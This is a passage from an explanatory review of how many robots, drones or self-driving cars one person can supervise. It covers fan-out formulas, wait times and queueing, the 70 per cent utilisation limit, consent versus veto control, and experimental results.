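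Crandall and colleagues then used the method with a real robot in a condemned building. Eight students who had driven the robot before guided it among boxes and played Tetris as the secondary task. In simulation, waypoints had been better than turn-by-turn commands in almost every respect. With the real robot, turn-by-turn commands gave higher peak performance, but performance decayed faster. The main reason was that the robot didn't know its position precisely, so a waypoint on the map did not always match the right place in the building. Neglect times measured in a simulator may therefore not apply to real robots, even if the same measurement method works for both.

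### Predicting a team of three

To test their predictions, Crandall and colleagues measured the curves with one group of people and used them to forecast the results of another. Thirteen people guided simulated robots in search of goals, again with enforced neglect. They used either turn-by-turn commands or a more autonomous scheme in which they dropped a marker on the map and the robot planned its own route there.

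From these curves, Crandall and colleagues predicted how long a person with three robots would take to collect nine goals. They did this for every mix of the two schemes, from three turn-by-turn robots to three marker robots, at three levels of maze complexity. Then 24 other people ran the three-robot teams (Crandall and colleagues give 23 in their 2003 report of the test). Unlike the fan-out equation in Olsen and Wood's competitions, these predictions could have been wrong.

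Most of the predictions were about right, especially in the simpler mazes. But in complex mazes, people whose teams had two or three turn-by-turn robots, which needed the most attention, finished much sooner than predicted.

They managed this with what Crandall and colleagues call a zone defence. People could not keep three robots moving, so they parked them in different parts of the maze and waited. When a goal appeared near a robot, they guided that robot to it, and they ignored any robot with no goal nearby. The strategy worked because any robot could collect any goal, so spreading the robots out shortened the distance to the next goal. The model assumes that the robots' tasks are independent, as they were in the first group, where each robot had its own goal and a parked robot contributed nothing.

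The model had predicted that a third robot would add nothing to what these same teams could do with two. Crandall and colleagues see this as a useful warning of overload, and the operators' change of strategy suggests that they were overloaded. The model also ranked the teams in almost exactly the order they finished. The method is therefore probably more reliable for choosing between control schemes than for predicting how long a mission will take. The experiment also didn't test fan-out directly, because every team had three robots and nobody looked for the team size at which performance stopped improving.

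Later studies disagree about whether the equation overestimates fan-out. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, reports three experiments in which a model with a divided neglect time predicted measured fan-out better than the older formulas, which overestimated it. In the simulations of *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, by contrast, the fan-out estimate was never too high, and the largest manageable team depended on how much neglect and interaction times varied as well as on their averages. Both results can be true, since a simulated operator presumably goes to the next robot as soon as the schedule allows, while a person has to judge when a robot needs help and often judges wrongly.

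## Why do waiting robots lower the number one person can handle?

The basic formula, NT/IT + 1, assumes that no robot waits for help. According to Nehme (2009), in *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, this requires that robots ask for help one after another and get it at once, and that the operator never sit idle while a robot needs attention or turn to the wrong robot. The formula also uses average times, so it ignores variation. Nehme argues that these assumptions make the estimate too high.

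Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting to the formula. They give three reasons why a robot waits:

- **Interaction wait** is the time a robot spends in trouble while the operator works on its problem. It is short in teleoperation, where small corrections follow each other quickly, but can be long when a drone needs a whole new mission.
- **Queueing wait** builds up while the operator is busy with another robot. If two toy robots stop at the same moment and the first takes 10 seconds to put right, the second has waited 10 seconds before anyone looks at it.
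- **Unnoticed wait** builds up when the operator does not realise that a robot needs help. Cummings and Mitchell attribute it to a loss of situation awareness and say it can last from seconds to minutes. Some problems start abruptly, such as an engine failure. Others, such as a navigation system that slowly drifts, are presumably easier to miss.

In the revised formula, wait time (WT) is the sum of the queueing and unnoticed waits:

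fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Interaction wait has no separate term because IT already includes it. The toy robot, with an NT of 40 seconds and an IT of 10, had a fan-out of five. If it also waits idle an average of 10 seconds for the operator, fan-out drops to 40/20 + 1 = 3. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as a more cautious upper limit and don't expect it to give the exact number of vehicles a person can control. Nehme thinks it is useful only for rough estimates early in a design.

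### Ten robots and one operator

Robots have to queue even if the operator notices every problem immediately. Nehme models the operator as a single server, like the only cashier in a shop, as earlier researchers had done with air traffic controllers and pilots.

If a robot has a mean NT of 90 seconds and a mean IT of 10 seconds, the basic formula gives a team of ten. Now suppose the operator never rests while a robot is waiting. Suppose also that both times vary randomly, following an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and long ones rare. A robot that has been running for two minutes is then no more likely to stop in the next second than one that has just set off.

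Let P(k) be the share of time during which k of the ten robots need attention, including the one the operator is helping. The other 10 − k robots each stop once every 90 seconds on average, and the operator puts one right every 10 seconds. In the long run, the number needing attention must rise from k to k + 1 as often as it falls back, so

P(k + 1) = P(k) × (10 − k) / 9

The shares add up to 1, which makes P(0) about 0.17, so the operator is free 17 per cent of the time and busy 83 per cent. This allows about five interactions a minute. Each interaction keeps a robot running for 90 seconds, so on average about 7.5 robots are working, 0.8 are getting help and 1.7 are queuing. The basic formula implied nine working, one getting help and none in the queue.

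Robots stop at irregular intervals, so they may have to wait for an operator who is free at other times. When all ten are running, the operator has nothing to do, but can't save that idle time for the moment when four stop together.

The same calculation for other team sizes gives these averages:

| Robots in team | Operator busy | Robots working | Robots queuing | Queueing wait per stop | Revised formula with this wait |
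|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 4.3 | 0.2 | 5 s | 6.9 |
| 6 | 56% | 5.0 | 0.4 | 7 s | 6.2 |
| 7 | 64% | 5.7 | 0.6 | 10 s | 5.6 |
| 8 | 71% | 6.4 | 0.9 | 13 s | 5.0 |
| 10 | 83% | 7.5 | 1.7 | 20 s | 4.0 |
| 15 | 98% | 8.8 | 5.2 | 53 s | 2.4 |

A designer who wants the operator to be busy less than 70 per cent of the time can allow at most seven robots. Going from ten robots to fifteen adds only 1.3 working robots on average and triples the queue. The operator can complete at most six interactions a minute, which is enough to keep no more than nine robots working, however large the team.

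The last column shows that the revised formula's answer depends on the size of the team in which waits are measured, because waits vary with team size. Waits from a team of ten give a fan-out of four, while waits from a team of five give almost seven. The largest team that doesn't exceed the fan-out estimated from its own waits has six robots. It is therefore best to measure waits in a team of about the size being considered.

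The formula also overstates the effect of queues. While one robot waits 20 seconds, the operator is helping others, and their interaction times already include that work. Adding the queueing wait to the denominator counts the work twice. An unnoticed wait is different, because the operator may be doing nothing useful in the meantime. Even though the formula gives these robots a fan-out of four, ten would get more done than four, because 7.5 of the ten are working.

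### Four drones, twelve people

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits in their simulation of a strike mission. Twelve people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four drones. They trained for 90 to 120 minutes and had to pass a practice mission before the test. Each then ran two half-hour sessions, a quiet one with seven events that forced a change of plan and a busy one with thirteen.

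Each person had one of four kinds of decision support. The "manual" version was a table of targets, times and next expected actions. The "passive" version showed the same information as a coloured timeline for each drone. The "active" version added predictions of when several drones would need the operator at once and suggested ways to avoid it. The "superactive" version combined the timeline with the automatic arming and firing described earlier.

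The software sorted the waits by what the operator was doing at the time:

| Wait | What counted | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Time from selecting a drone in trouble to sending it a solution | 81.5 s | 57.6 s |
| Queueing | Two or more drones needed help, and the operator went straight from one to the next | 35.0 s | 43.4 s |
| Unnoticed | A drone needed help, and the operator was not engaged in any task | 263.7 s | 239.7 s |

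Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the quiet sessions and 72 per cent in the busy ones. Typically, the operator forgot to arm and fire at a target, left a drone circling for no reason, or let one fly into a threat area without trying to redirect it.

The software couldn't detect whether an operator had noticed a problem, so Cummings and Mitchell took inactivity to mean that the operator hadn't. They may therefore have counted some thinking time, such as time spent silently choosing between two routes, as time when the problem went unnoticed. Cummings and Mitchell also couldn't separate the time operators needed to reorient themselves after switching drones from the time they spent solving the problem, because a log of cursor movements doesn't show when one ends and the other begins.

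Still, people miss problems with real drone models too. *Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams in UAV Operations*, a study of people managing the ScanEagle drone, found that five of six operators violated airspace rules when they had more than one aircraft. It also recorded errors that nobody noticed, and operators said they struggled to avoid tunnel vision while dealing with a problem.

Monitoring alone may limit how many robots one person can supervise. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* examines monitoring separately from fixing problems, whereas most earlier studies combined the two. In its experiment, 24 people monitored between three and nine simulated self-driving vehicles in a suburban setting. Coventry University reported in 2025 that five vehicles were enough to keep operations efficient without overwhelming the person monitoring them.

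When Cummings and Mitchell included the waits from the busy sessions in their formula, predicted capacity fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the decision support. The 36 per cent drop was for the superactive version, which fired automatically. That should have removed most of the queueing and interaction, but people still failed to notice when a plan needed changing.

These percentages show how much waiting there was, but not that the revised formula predicts capacity better, since adding a positive number to the denominator always lowers the result. Testing the prediction would have required varying the number of drones, and everyone had four. Cummings and Mitchell do point out that people using the active version clearly struggled to control their four drones, and that only the revised estimate reflected this.

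### The aid that made things worse

The active version should have helped by warning people of busy periods in advance. It usually suggested postponing a strike, and the operator had to request the delay from a simulated commander. A request made 15 minutes ahead was almost certain to succeed, and one made just before the deadline was certain to fail, so planning early helped. But moving one strike usually changed when the drone reached its later targets, and removing one clash sometimes created another.

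Whenever people supervising the four drones had a free moment, they worked on clashes that might occur later, and they stopped keeping track of what the drones were doing at the time. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, attribute this to the display of predictions, which led people to try to perfect the whole schedule when they should have been fixing problems in the next few minutes. Late in the busy sessions, several difficult changes of plan then arrived together and formed long queues.

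Individual interactions took about as long with the active version as with the superactive version, and less time than with the other two. But queueing waits in the busy sessions were as long as with the plain table, and Mitchell and colleagues found that overall performance was worst with the active version. Measuring only interaction time would have made it look like a success. The superactive version did best on several measures, but its users destroyed more friendly targets by mistake, so short waits are not enough to make a system safe.

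The comparison of aids is weak evidence. Only three people used each version, so one person who fixated on the schedule would supply a third of the data for that aid. The difference in unnoticed waits across all four versions was not statistically significant, and the difference between the active and superactive versions in the busy sessions was only just significant (p = 0.046, with a usual cut-off of 0.05). The evidence for the large share of unnoticed waits is stronger because it comes from all twelve people, though they all had the same mission and the same number of drones.

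### Where the 70 per cent figure comes from

Cummings and Mitchell cite three works for their statement that performance gets markedly worse above 70 per cent utilisation. One is an earlier experiment by Cummings with Tomahawk missiles. The others are a 1983 book by Rouse on models of human–machine interaction and a 1978 paper by Schmidt that treats an air traffic controller's work as a queue.

Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan summarise the missile experiment in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*. Operators supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles that flew themselves and needed only high-level instructions. With 16 missiles, performance and situation awareness were significantly worse at both a slow and a fast pace, and the time operators spent on tasks reached saturation. Air traffic studies had found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft. Cummings and colleagues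 call these results somewhat narrow in scope. Because the experiment tested only three team sizes, it can show that performance and awareness decline between 12 and 16 missiles, but it can't place the change at exactly 70 per cent.

Queueing theory doesn't supply a threshold either. If requests arrive at random from a very large fleet and interaction times are exponential, then

average queueing wait = IT × utilisation / (1 − utilisation)

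With an IT of 10 seconds, the wait is 10 seconds at 50 per cent utilisation, 23 seconds at 70 per cent, 40 seconds at 80 per cent and 90 seconds at 90 per cent. The wait grows faster and faster as utilisation rises, with no sudden bend at 70 per cent. Any threshold must come from how people behave when busy, or from how long a particular mission can tolerate a waiting vehicle.

Nehme collected more detailed data on how people behave in an online experiment where they supervised teams of simulated vehicles for ten minutes. He divided each session into four periods and compared how busy a person was in each period (their utilisation) with how long they took to react when a new threat appeared on a vehicle's path. In teams of identical vehicles, people reacted more slowly at 70 to 80 per cent utilisation than at 60 to 70, and they were also slower at 80 to 90. In the two kinds of mixed team,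 people clearly slowed down only at 80 to 90 per cent. Scores for all teams together were significantly lower at 70 to 80 per cent than at 60 to 70, and lower still at 80 to 90.

This fits a decline that starts around 70 or 80 per cent utilisation. But Nehme didn't assign people to levels of utilisation, and someone who reacts late may end up with more to do, so slow reactions could partly cause high utilisation. The evidence conflicts on whether people also react slowly when they have too little to do. One kind of mixed team showed this at 30 to 40 per cent utilisation, and the other showed the reverse.

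### Simulating an operator who gets overloaded

Nehme also built these delays into a simulation. The simulated operator notices problems immediately at moderate utilisation and takes longer the further utilisation rises above or falls below that range. This partly limits overload, because an operator who notices problems late completes fewer tasks and so becomes less busy.

He compared the simulation with an earlier experiment in which people supervised two, four, six or eight vehicles. Without the added delays, the simulation overestimated scores and utilisation for the three larger teams. The best of the three versions he tried had no delay between 30 and 70 per cent utilisation. This agrees with the 70 per cent figure but does little to confirm it, because he set the 30 to 70 range himself and then adjusted the size of the delays to fit the same data.

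Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, found that busier people kept vehicles waiting longer, but their 74 participants appear to come from the same online experiment, so the finding is not independent support. When they included this relationship in their simulation, it reproduced the original data more accurately and made better predictions for teams with a different make-up. The better predictions matter more to a designer, who needs to know about teams that nobody has tried. Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic Operator Overload*, later adapted the fan-out work into a model that follows workload as it changes.

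Seventy per cent is therefore a sensible planning limit, but the evidence doesn't show a sharp difference between operators just above it and those just below. The figure is also an average, so an operator who is busy for 60 per cent of an hour may still be overwhelmed for ten minutes of it.

### What a wait costs

Fan-out treats all waits alike, although their consequences differ. A toy robot that stands beside a tree for 20 seconds loses 20 seconds of travel, but a drone that circles for 20 seconds may miss the period in which it is allowed to strike. An underwater vehicle that has to surface to communicate may be in danger the whole time it waits. Nehme objects that even the revised formula gives designers no way to specify their goal, whether that is as many targets as possible, short waits or a manageable workload.

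*Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* (Cummings, Nehme and Crandall, 2007) presents a model that relates the operator's performance to the mission's costs and complexity. The ten-robot example shows how costs change the best team size. Suppose that keeping a robot in the team costs 60 per cent of what a constantly working robot earns. The eighth robot adds 0.65 of a working robot and is worth having, but the ninth adds only 0.58, so the best team has eight. If the cost rises to 75 per cent, the best team has six, even though the robots and the operator are the same.

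*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* puts one operator's capacity at five drones for attacks on enemy air defences, after accounting for workload and the demands of the operation. People did well with any of the decision aids in quiet conditions, but their performance got worse in busy ones. The figure of five is therefore specific to that mission, and experiments with other vehicles and tasks have produced different numbers. Attending to the vehicles in a better order can also shorten the most harmful waits without changing the size of the team.

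## How many robots and drones have people supervised in experiments?

Experiments published up to 2007 put the number of vehicles that one person can control at anywhere from one to twelve. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues set these figures beside the amount of work that each vehicle did for itself. They rated the automation in each control loop on the ten-step scale introduced earlier. Step 1 means no automation, steps 4–5 are management by consent (the operator must approve), step 6 is management by exception (the operator can only veto), and at steps 7–10 the software acts alone. Motion control was at steps 7–10 in every study, so nobody had to keep an aircraft stable by hand. The other two loops varied:

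| Vehicles | Navigation | Mission | Maximum | Where the maximum comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance drones, steered by hand | 1 | 1 | 1 | Pilots flew one and two |
| Reconnaissance drones with autopilot | 4–5 | 1 | 2 | Pilots flew one and two |
| Reconnaissance drones with automatic alerts | 1 | 4–5 | 2 | Pilots flew one and two |
| Drones in the experiments by Ruff and colleagues | 4–6 | 4–5 | 4 | Nobody had more than four |
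| Combat drones with software that proposed plans | 4–5 | 4–5 | 4 | Design decision after tests with four, six and eight |
| Combat drones attacking air defences | 4–5 | 3–5 | 5 | Estimate from a model |
| Munitions that search a wide area | 7–10 | 4–6 | 8 | Researchers' judgement after a demonstration |
| Airliners under air traffic control | 6 | None | 11 | Included for comparison |
| Tomahawk missiles | 7–10 | 4–5 | 12 | Performance fell with 16 |

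Three of the studies arrive at four or five vehicles per operator. In all three, the software helped with navigation and usually waited for the operator's approval before acting on the mission. The choice of team sizes explains part of the convergence that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues see in these results. Ruff and colleagues tested no more than four drones. Dunlap (2006) tested four, six and eight combat drones, then limited the final design to four. The figure of five comes from a model that draws on the wait-time experiment, in which every participant supervised four. The model predicted that performance would decline markedly beyond about five drones. When it penalized fuel use, missed targets and delays, the best team size was only two to four.

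The remaining figures are 8, 11 and 12. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues associate this rise with management by exception in either the navigation loop or the mission loop. Judging by their own ratings, navigation seems to matter more. The missile operators handled the most vehicles, even though they still had to approve mission decisions, because the missiles navigated themselves.

Cummings and Guerlain (2007) obtained the figure of twelve in the Tomahawk experiment described earlier, where operators redirected missiles in flight. Performance fell only with the largest group of missiles, so the limit for that task is between 12 and 15. Each missile also needed little from the operator, because it makes one fast trip with hardly any time or fuel for intervention beyond the choice of a target. Lewis and colleagues (2006) judged eight search munitions manageable, assuming that the munitions would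 detect targets and divide the work among themselves, which no operational system could do in 2007. The airliners had their own crews, and the controllers only had to keep them safely apart.

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues warn against treating any of these numbers as the maximum for a given level of automation. They assigned the levels afterwards, to studies designed to answer other questions, and in many of the simulations the level changed during the mission. The studies also differed in what counted as controlling a vehicle. In most of them, an expert observer decided whether performance was acceptable, so there was no common threshold. All the studies used simulators, and in all but the air traffic study, the vehicles in a team were identical. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues expect the real number to depend also on the system's reliability, the pace of the mission, the communication links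 and the operator's training.

### One drone or two

The figures for reconnaissance drones come from Dixon, Wickens and Chang (2005). *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment* (Wickens, Dixon and Chang, 2003) describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment. Thirty-six student pilots, all with at least a private licence, flew one mission with a single drone and another with two. Each drone had its own screen, joystick and keypad.

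The simulated drones held their speed and height by themselves, and the pilot set the heading by twisting the joystick. Each drone had to fly ten legs of five to eight minutes. At the end of each leg the pilot circled a building, zoomed in and answered a question about the tanks and helicopters around it. Along the way the pilot had to look for a camouflaged bunker and watch four gauges for faults. Twelve pilots used these basic controls. Another twelve heard their instructions and an alarm for each fault, and the last twelve typed in the coordinates of the next building and let an autopilot steer.

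| Controls | Bunkers found, one drone | Bunkers found, two drones | Faults noticed, one drone | Faults noticed, two drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 57% | 40% | 85% | 73% |
| Spoken instructions and alarms | 45% | 28% | 92% | 98% |
| Autopilot | 92% | 79% | 93% | 83% |

The second drone made no significant difference to how accurately the pilots steered or how quickly they reported on the buildings. They prioritized this main mission, and their search for bunkers got worse. Alarms helped them notice faults but did not improve the search. The autopilot helped with both, and pilots with two drones on autopilot found a larger share of the bunkers than pilots who steered one drone by hand.

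Cummings, Bruni and colleagues put the maximum for hand-steered drones at one, but the same data could support two. Each drone passed ten bunkers. At the rates in the table, a pilot with basic controls would find about 5.7 bunkers with one drone and 8 with two. By the plateau method of measuring fan-out, the second drone was worth having because total output was still rising. The maximum is one only if each drone must perform nearly as well as it would alone.

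The experiment also tested the fan-out formulas' assumption that a person attends to one thing at a time. Wickens and colleagues reasoned that if this were strictly true, a second drone should roughly double every loss in performance. Some results fitted this prediction, but others didn't, especially those for the alarms, which pilots could hear while looking at something else. In an earlier experiment by Wickens and Dixon, however, alarms didn't help when the pilot was absorbed in inspecting a target. Sound therefore seems to make it easier to monitor more vehicles, but not to solve two hard problems at once.

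### Four, eight and twelve search robots

Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tested larger teams to find the point where adding robots stops helping. In *Scaling effects in multi-robot control* (Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues, 2008), people used 4, 8 or 12 ground robots to search for disaster victims in a realistic simulation. The team's performance improved from 4 robots to 8 and got worse from 8 to 12. Operators' workload rose with every increase, and each robot achieved less. Velagapudi and colleagues consider this consistent with earlier evidence for a limit of 8 to 12 robots under direct human control. Because the study tested only three team sizes, the best size could be anywhere from 5 to 11.

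These robots had little autonomy. The operator chose their paths and also aimed their cameras to look for victims. *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (2009) separated the two jobs to find out which one caused the trouble. One group of operators did both jobs, a second only directed the robots to explore as much ground as possible, and a third only worked the cameras while the robots followed preset paths similar to those the other two groups had chosen.

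In *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* (2010), Wang, Hsu and colleagues report that with 12 robots, people who did the whole task explored about as much ground as people who only explored, but found only half as many victims as people who only searched. The researchers conclude that navigation limits how many robots one person can supervise and is the best job to automate, and that people should be left to recognize victims.

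Operators' priorities also affected the results. People who did both jobs could have explored less and searched more carefully, but they kept the robots moving and missed victims, much as the pilots had missed bunkers. Both experiments support automating navigation, since the autopilot raised the share of bunkers found with one drone from 57 to 92 per cent. It is less certain how many more search robots one person could supervise this way, because a preset path in a simulation never goes wrong, whereas an operator with real self-navigating robots would sometimes have to rescue one.

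The three papers describe the same pattern at the same team sizes and may share participants, so they don't count as three independent confirmations. Their result is also hard to square with the table of earlier studies, because the search robots had less help with navigation than the combat drones, yet the best of the three team sizes was eight instead of four or five. One likely reason is that a ground robot can stand still while it waits, without missing a deadline or flying into danger. Another is that the Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon researchers looked for the peak in the whole team's performance and didn't require each robot to meet a standard. Experiments with swarms of a hundred or more robots also differ from the earlier studies, because the operator commands the group instead of each robot.

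### Approving each action or vetoing it

Automating navigation doesn't settle who should make decisions about the mission. The main evidence for management by consent comes from Ruff and colleagues. In their 2002 experiment with up to four drones, it led to better performance, better ratings of situation awareness and more trust than either manual control or management by exception. Less reliable automation reduced trust more as the number of drones grew, but trust was higher when people took an active part in planning and carrying out decisions.

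Ruff and colleagues found no difference in a later study. Together, the two results suggest that any advantage of consent depends on the task or the quality of the automation.

Dunlap also chose consent for the combat drones in the table, so nothing happened without the operator's approval. The software proposed targets and routes, and the operator could accept the plan, reject it or enter another. The proposals were usually correct, and operators fell into the habit of accepting them automatically. At the higher levels of automation, they then attacked more things that weren't targets. People often cite this automation bias as a danger of the veto arrangement because of the Patriot shootings, but Dunlap's operators showed it under consent. Cummings (2004) likewise found in the laboratory that people tend to approve even an unreliable computer's recommendations.

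The main argument for exception over consent is the operator's workload. Suppose that under consent each drone makes one proposal a minute and a proper check takes ten seconds. Six drones then fill the operator's time completely. With twelve, the operator must either let proposals pile up or spend only five seconds on each. The shorter checks appear to double capacity, but they may miss a bad proposal. An operator who approved everything without looking could handle any number of drones. A capacity figure obtained under consent therefore means little unless the experiment included bad proposals and counted how many the operator approved.

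People also have trouble with frequent requests in practice. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* describes an experiment in which software planned routes and divided tasks among several vehicles, and prompted the operator to consider new plans at one of three rates. Rapid prompting could cause high workload and worse overall system performance. Poor performance was also associated with disagreement among operators about when to accept a prompt, and with negative attitudes towards drones in general. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues cite other experiments in which operators had to approve the software's actions, and performance dropped sharply as the work increased.

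Management by exception removes these requests for approval, but the operator still needs to check the system's decisions, as the mistaken strikes on friendly targets in the wait-time experiment showed. Neither arrangement guarantees that a person has examined the decision. Under management by consent, however, the system does nothing when the operator is too busy to respond, which is safer if the action is a missile launch.

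A designer can choose different arrangements for different parts of a vehicle's work. The Tomahawk missiles navigated on their own, while the operator approved decisions about the mission, and this combination produced the highest figure in the table. It reserves the operator's approval for the decisions where a mistake would be most serious.

### Twelve delivery drones

In more recent experiments, vehicles handle routine navigation by themselves, and researchers have concentrated on what happens when something interrupts it. *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, by Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson, analyses a NASA study in which twelve pilots each supervised 12 highly automated drones delivering food in a simulation of San Diego. The researchers changed the scenarios after the first two pilots and used data from the other ten.

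Each pilot ran four trials of about 15 minutes. Twice in each trial, a temporary no-fly zone closed part of a flight corridor, and the pilot had to reroute every drone whose path it blocked. Each zone affected two drones in some trials and four in others. In half the trials, the software suggested new routes. These suggestions ignored terrain height, so the pilot also had to correct the altitude of some drones.

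Because of pandemic restrictions, the pilots watched the screen over a video link and spoke their commands to a researcher, who entered them. This split the workload between two people. The response times also include the time it took to speak, so they are a poor guide to how quickly a pilot with direct control would act.

Chandarana and colleagues used the timings to predict whether a pilot would rate each kind of workload above or below the median. Their predictions were right about 76 per cent of the time for effort, 75 per cent for mental demand, and 64 to 66 per cent for frustration and time pressure. Guessing would be right about half the time. The researchers used the same small data set to choose the best combination from seven measures, so the accuracy for new pilots would probably be lower.

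The time a pilot took to send the first new route helped predict all four kinds of workload. This time includes turning to the affected drone and working out what is wrong, which fits the earlier finding that regaining context is a large part of interaction time. The number of blocked drones also helped predict effort. Every fleet had 12 drones, so fleet size could not be used as a predictor.

The study therefore doesn't show that 12 is a maximum, or even that 12 such drones are harder to supervise than six. At least eight of the 12 needed no new route when a zone appeared. The zones also show a weakness in the basic fan-out formula. If one closed corridor blocks four drones, all four need the operator at the same time, however long each can normally fly alone. So two fleets with the same average neglect time can produce very different workloads, depending on how often problems coincide.

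Other aviation work also suggests that the number of aircraft is a poor measure of an operator's workload. Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems* (2025) describes research on several operators with many aircraft. In the operations studied, performance and workload changed mainly with the amount of communication required, and less with the number of aircraft. Samantha Emerson, who leads the NASA contract at the research company Aptima, told DroneLife (2026) that the limits also depend on how dense the surrounding air traffic is and how large an area the operator monitors.

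NASA intends for several operators to share one pool of aircraft, but in the food-delivery study each pilot worked alone and was asked to imagine colleagues with their own fleets. *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures* examined how workload, trust and self-confidence affected the way ten drone experts allocated tasks in a simulated package-delivery operation. *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) used a desktop simulation to study how the burden of coordination grows when several operators share remotely piloted aircraft.

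### Three to nine self-driving cars

The Coventry experiment described earlier removed almost all the interaction from the job. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, the 24 participants only had to spot a car that needed help and pass it to another operator. According to *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), each person watched three, five, seven and nine cars in separate 15-minute periods, using recorded video of the drives on a single 50-inch screen. The simulated cars drove themselves, usually displayed a text message explaining why they had stopped, and requested assistance when the automated system determined that they needed it.

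People had the best situation awareness with five cars and monitored best with five to seven. They could monitor nine for a while without a significant drop in performance. With three, they tended to micromanage and called for help when the car didn't need any. Supervising too few vehicles can therefore waste the time of whoever carries out the interventions.

These cars were far more autonomous than the search robots of 2008, yet the recommended number is no higher. Traffic is harder to judge than a simulated search area, and the participants watched a separate video for each car. A person who also had to fix problems would presumably manage fewer cars than someone who only watched. However, the experiment tested no more than nine cars, so it can't show the number at which monitoring fails. Participants' decisions also had no effect on the recordings, so nobody had to deal with the results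 of a mistake.

People relied heavily on what the cars reported. They called an operator 92 per cent of the time when a car requested help, and left it alone 94 per cent of the time when it didn't. This saves a lot of attention if the messages are right, but it is risky if a car gets stuck without detecting it. The experiment included stops for which the car reported no reason.

People were also more likely to intervene the longer a car stood still, whether or not it needed them (r = 0.83). More than half of the needless interventions came while passengers were getting in or out. Some participants said they couldn't tell how boarding was going and suggested a camera inside the car.

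A border round the video usually turned amber once a car had been stationary for ten seconds. When Bogg and Birrell left this signal out for one long stop in each trial, people intervened more often, whether the stop was designed to prompt a call or was harmless. Bogg and Birrell had expected people to miss more problems, and think the amber border reassured them that the car had registered the stop. That reassurance could delay help in a real failure. The stop without the signal always came last for that car, so its position in the trial may also have affected the result.

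An alert can therefore make people willing to leave a vehicle alone for longer, even if the vehicle is no more capable. Perkins and colleagues treat that willingness as separate from ability in their fan-out model, and the Coventry result shows why a designer would want to measure both. *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, a review of remote driving, reports that some companies propose more than 30 vehicles for each remote operator. That is many more than this experiment tested.

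## What must be measured besides neglect time and interaction time?

Two robots can have the same neglect time and interaction time but do different amounts of work. The made-up robot starts at 90 per cent of its capacity and loses one point a second while the operator is away for 26 seconds. A second robot could stay at 90 per cent for those 26 seconds and then drop at once to the level the first has reached. If the operator needs 10 seconds to restore either robot, the basic formula gives both a fan-out of 3.6, although the second does more work during neglect.

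Neglect time and interaction time also don't show a designer what to improve. In *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction*, Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues proposed a shared set of measures for the system, the operator and the robot, so that researchers could compare results across applications. They recommend neglect tolerance as a general measure of a robot's autonomy, but warn that it depends on the task, robot, interface and user all at once. It therefore can't show how a robot fails.

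Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, add measures of performance to the two times. They average the recovery and decay curves described earlier, which they write as II(t), for "interaction impact", and NI(t), for "neglect impact". Both vary from one occasion to the next, so the formulas use the expected value, E:

average performance during interaction = (1/IT) × ∫ E[II(t)] dt, from t = 0 to IT

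average performance during neglect = (1/NT) × ∫ E[NI(t)] dt, from t = 0 to NT

Each integral adds up performance over a period, and dividing by the length of the period gives the average. The robot that declines steadily averages 77 per cent during neglect and about 70 per cent during interaction. The other robot averages 90 per cent during neglect.

### Three classes of metric

These averages still describe one robot at a time. With a single robot, there are two control loops: the operator exchanges information and commands with the robot, and the robot senses and acts on its surroundings. With several robots, the operator can attend to only one while neglecting the rest, so results also depend on how the operator divides attention. Crandall and Cummings therefore sort metrics into three classes:

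| Class | What it measures | Example metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction efficiency | How well a robot does with the operator's attention | Interaction time, average performance during interaction, the operator's awareness of that robot's situation |
| Neglect efficiency | How well a robot does without it | Neglect time, average performance during neglect |
| Attention allocation efficiency | How well the operator divides attention | Time taken to choose a robot, unnoticed waits, awareness of the whole team, share of choices that match the best policy |

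Some metrics belong to more than one class. Queueing wait depends on all three classes, because a queue grows when robots often need help, when each robot's problem takes a long time to fix, or when the operator spends time on the wrong robot.

Crandall and Cummings propose three tests for a good set of metrics. The set should contain key performance parameters, which measure part of a system and indicate how well the whole system works. It should identify the limits of both the operator and the robots. It should also predict performance in untested conditions, such as with a larger team. They focus on prediction because they think any set that can predict performance must also pass the other two tests. Without prediction, designers would need a separate user study for every combination of mission, environment and team.

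### Twelve people and an exploding maze

To test their metrics, Crandall and Cummings had 12 people send simulated robots into an unfamiliar maze to collect objects. The operator chose each robot's destination, and the robot planned its own route. Before a robot could pick up an object, the operator had to find a named city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for identifying something in a camera image. After eight minutes the maze "blew up", destroying any robots still inside. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

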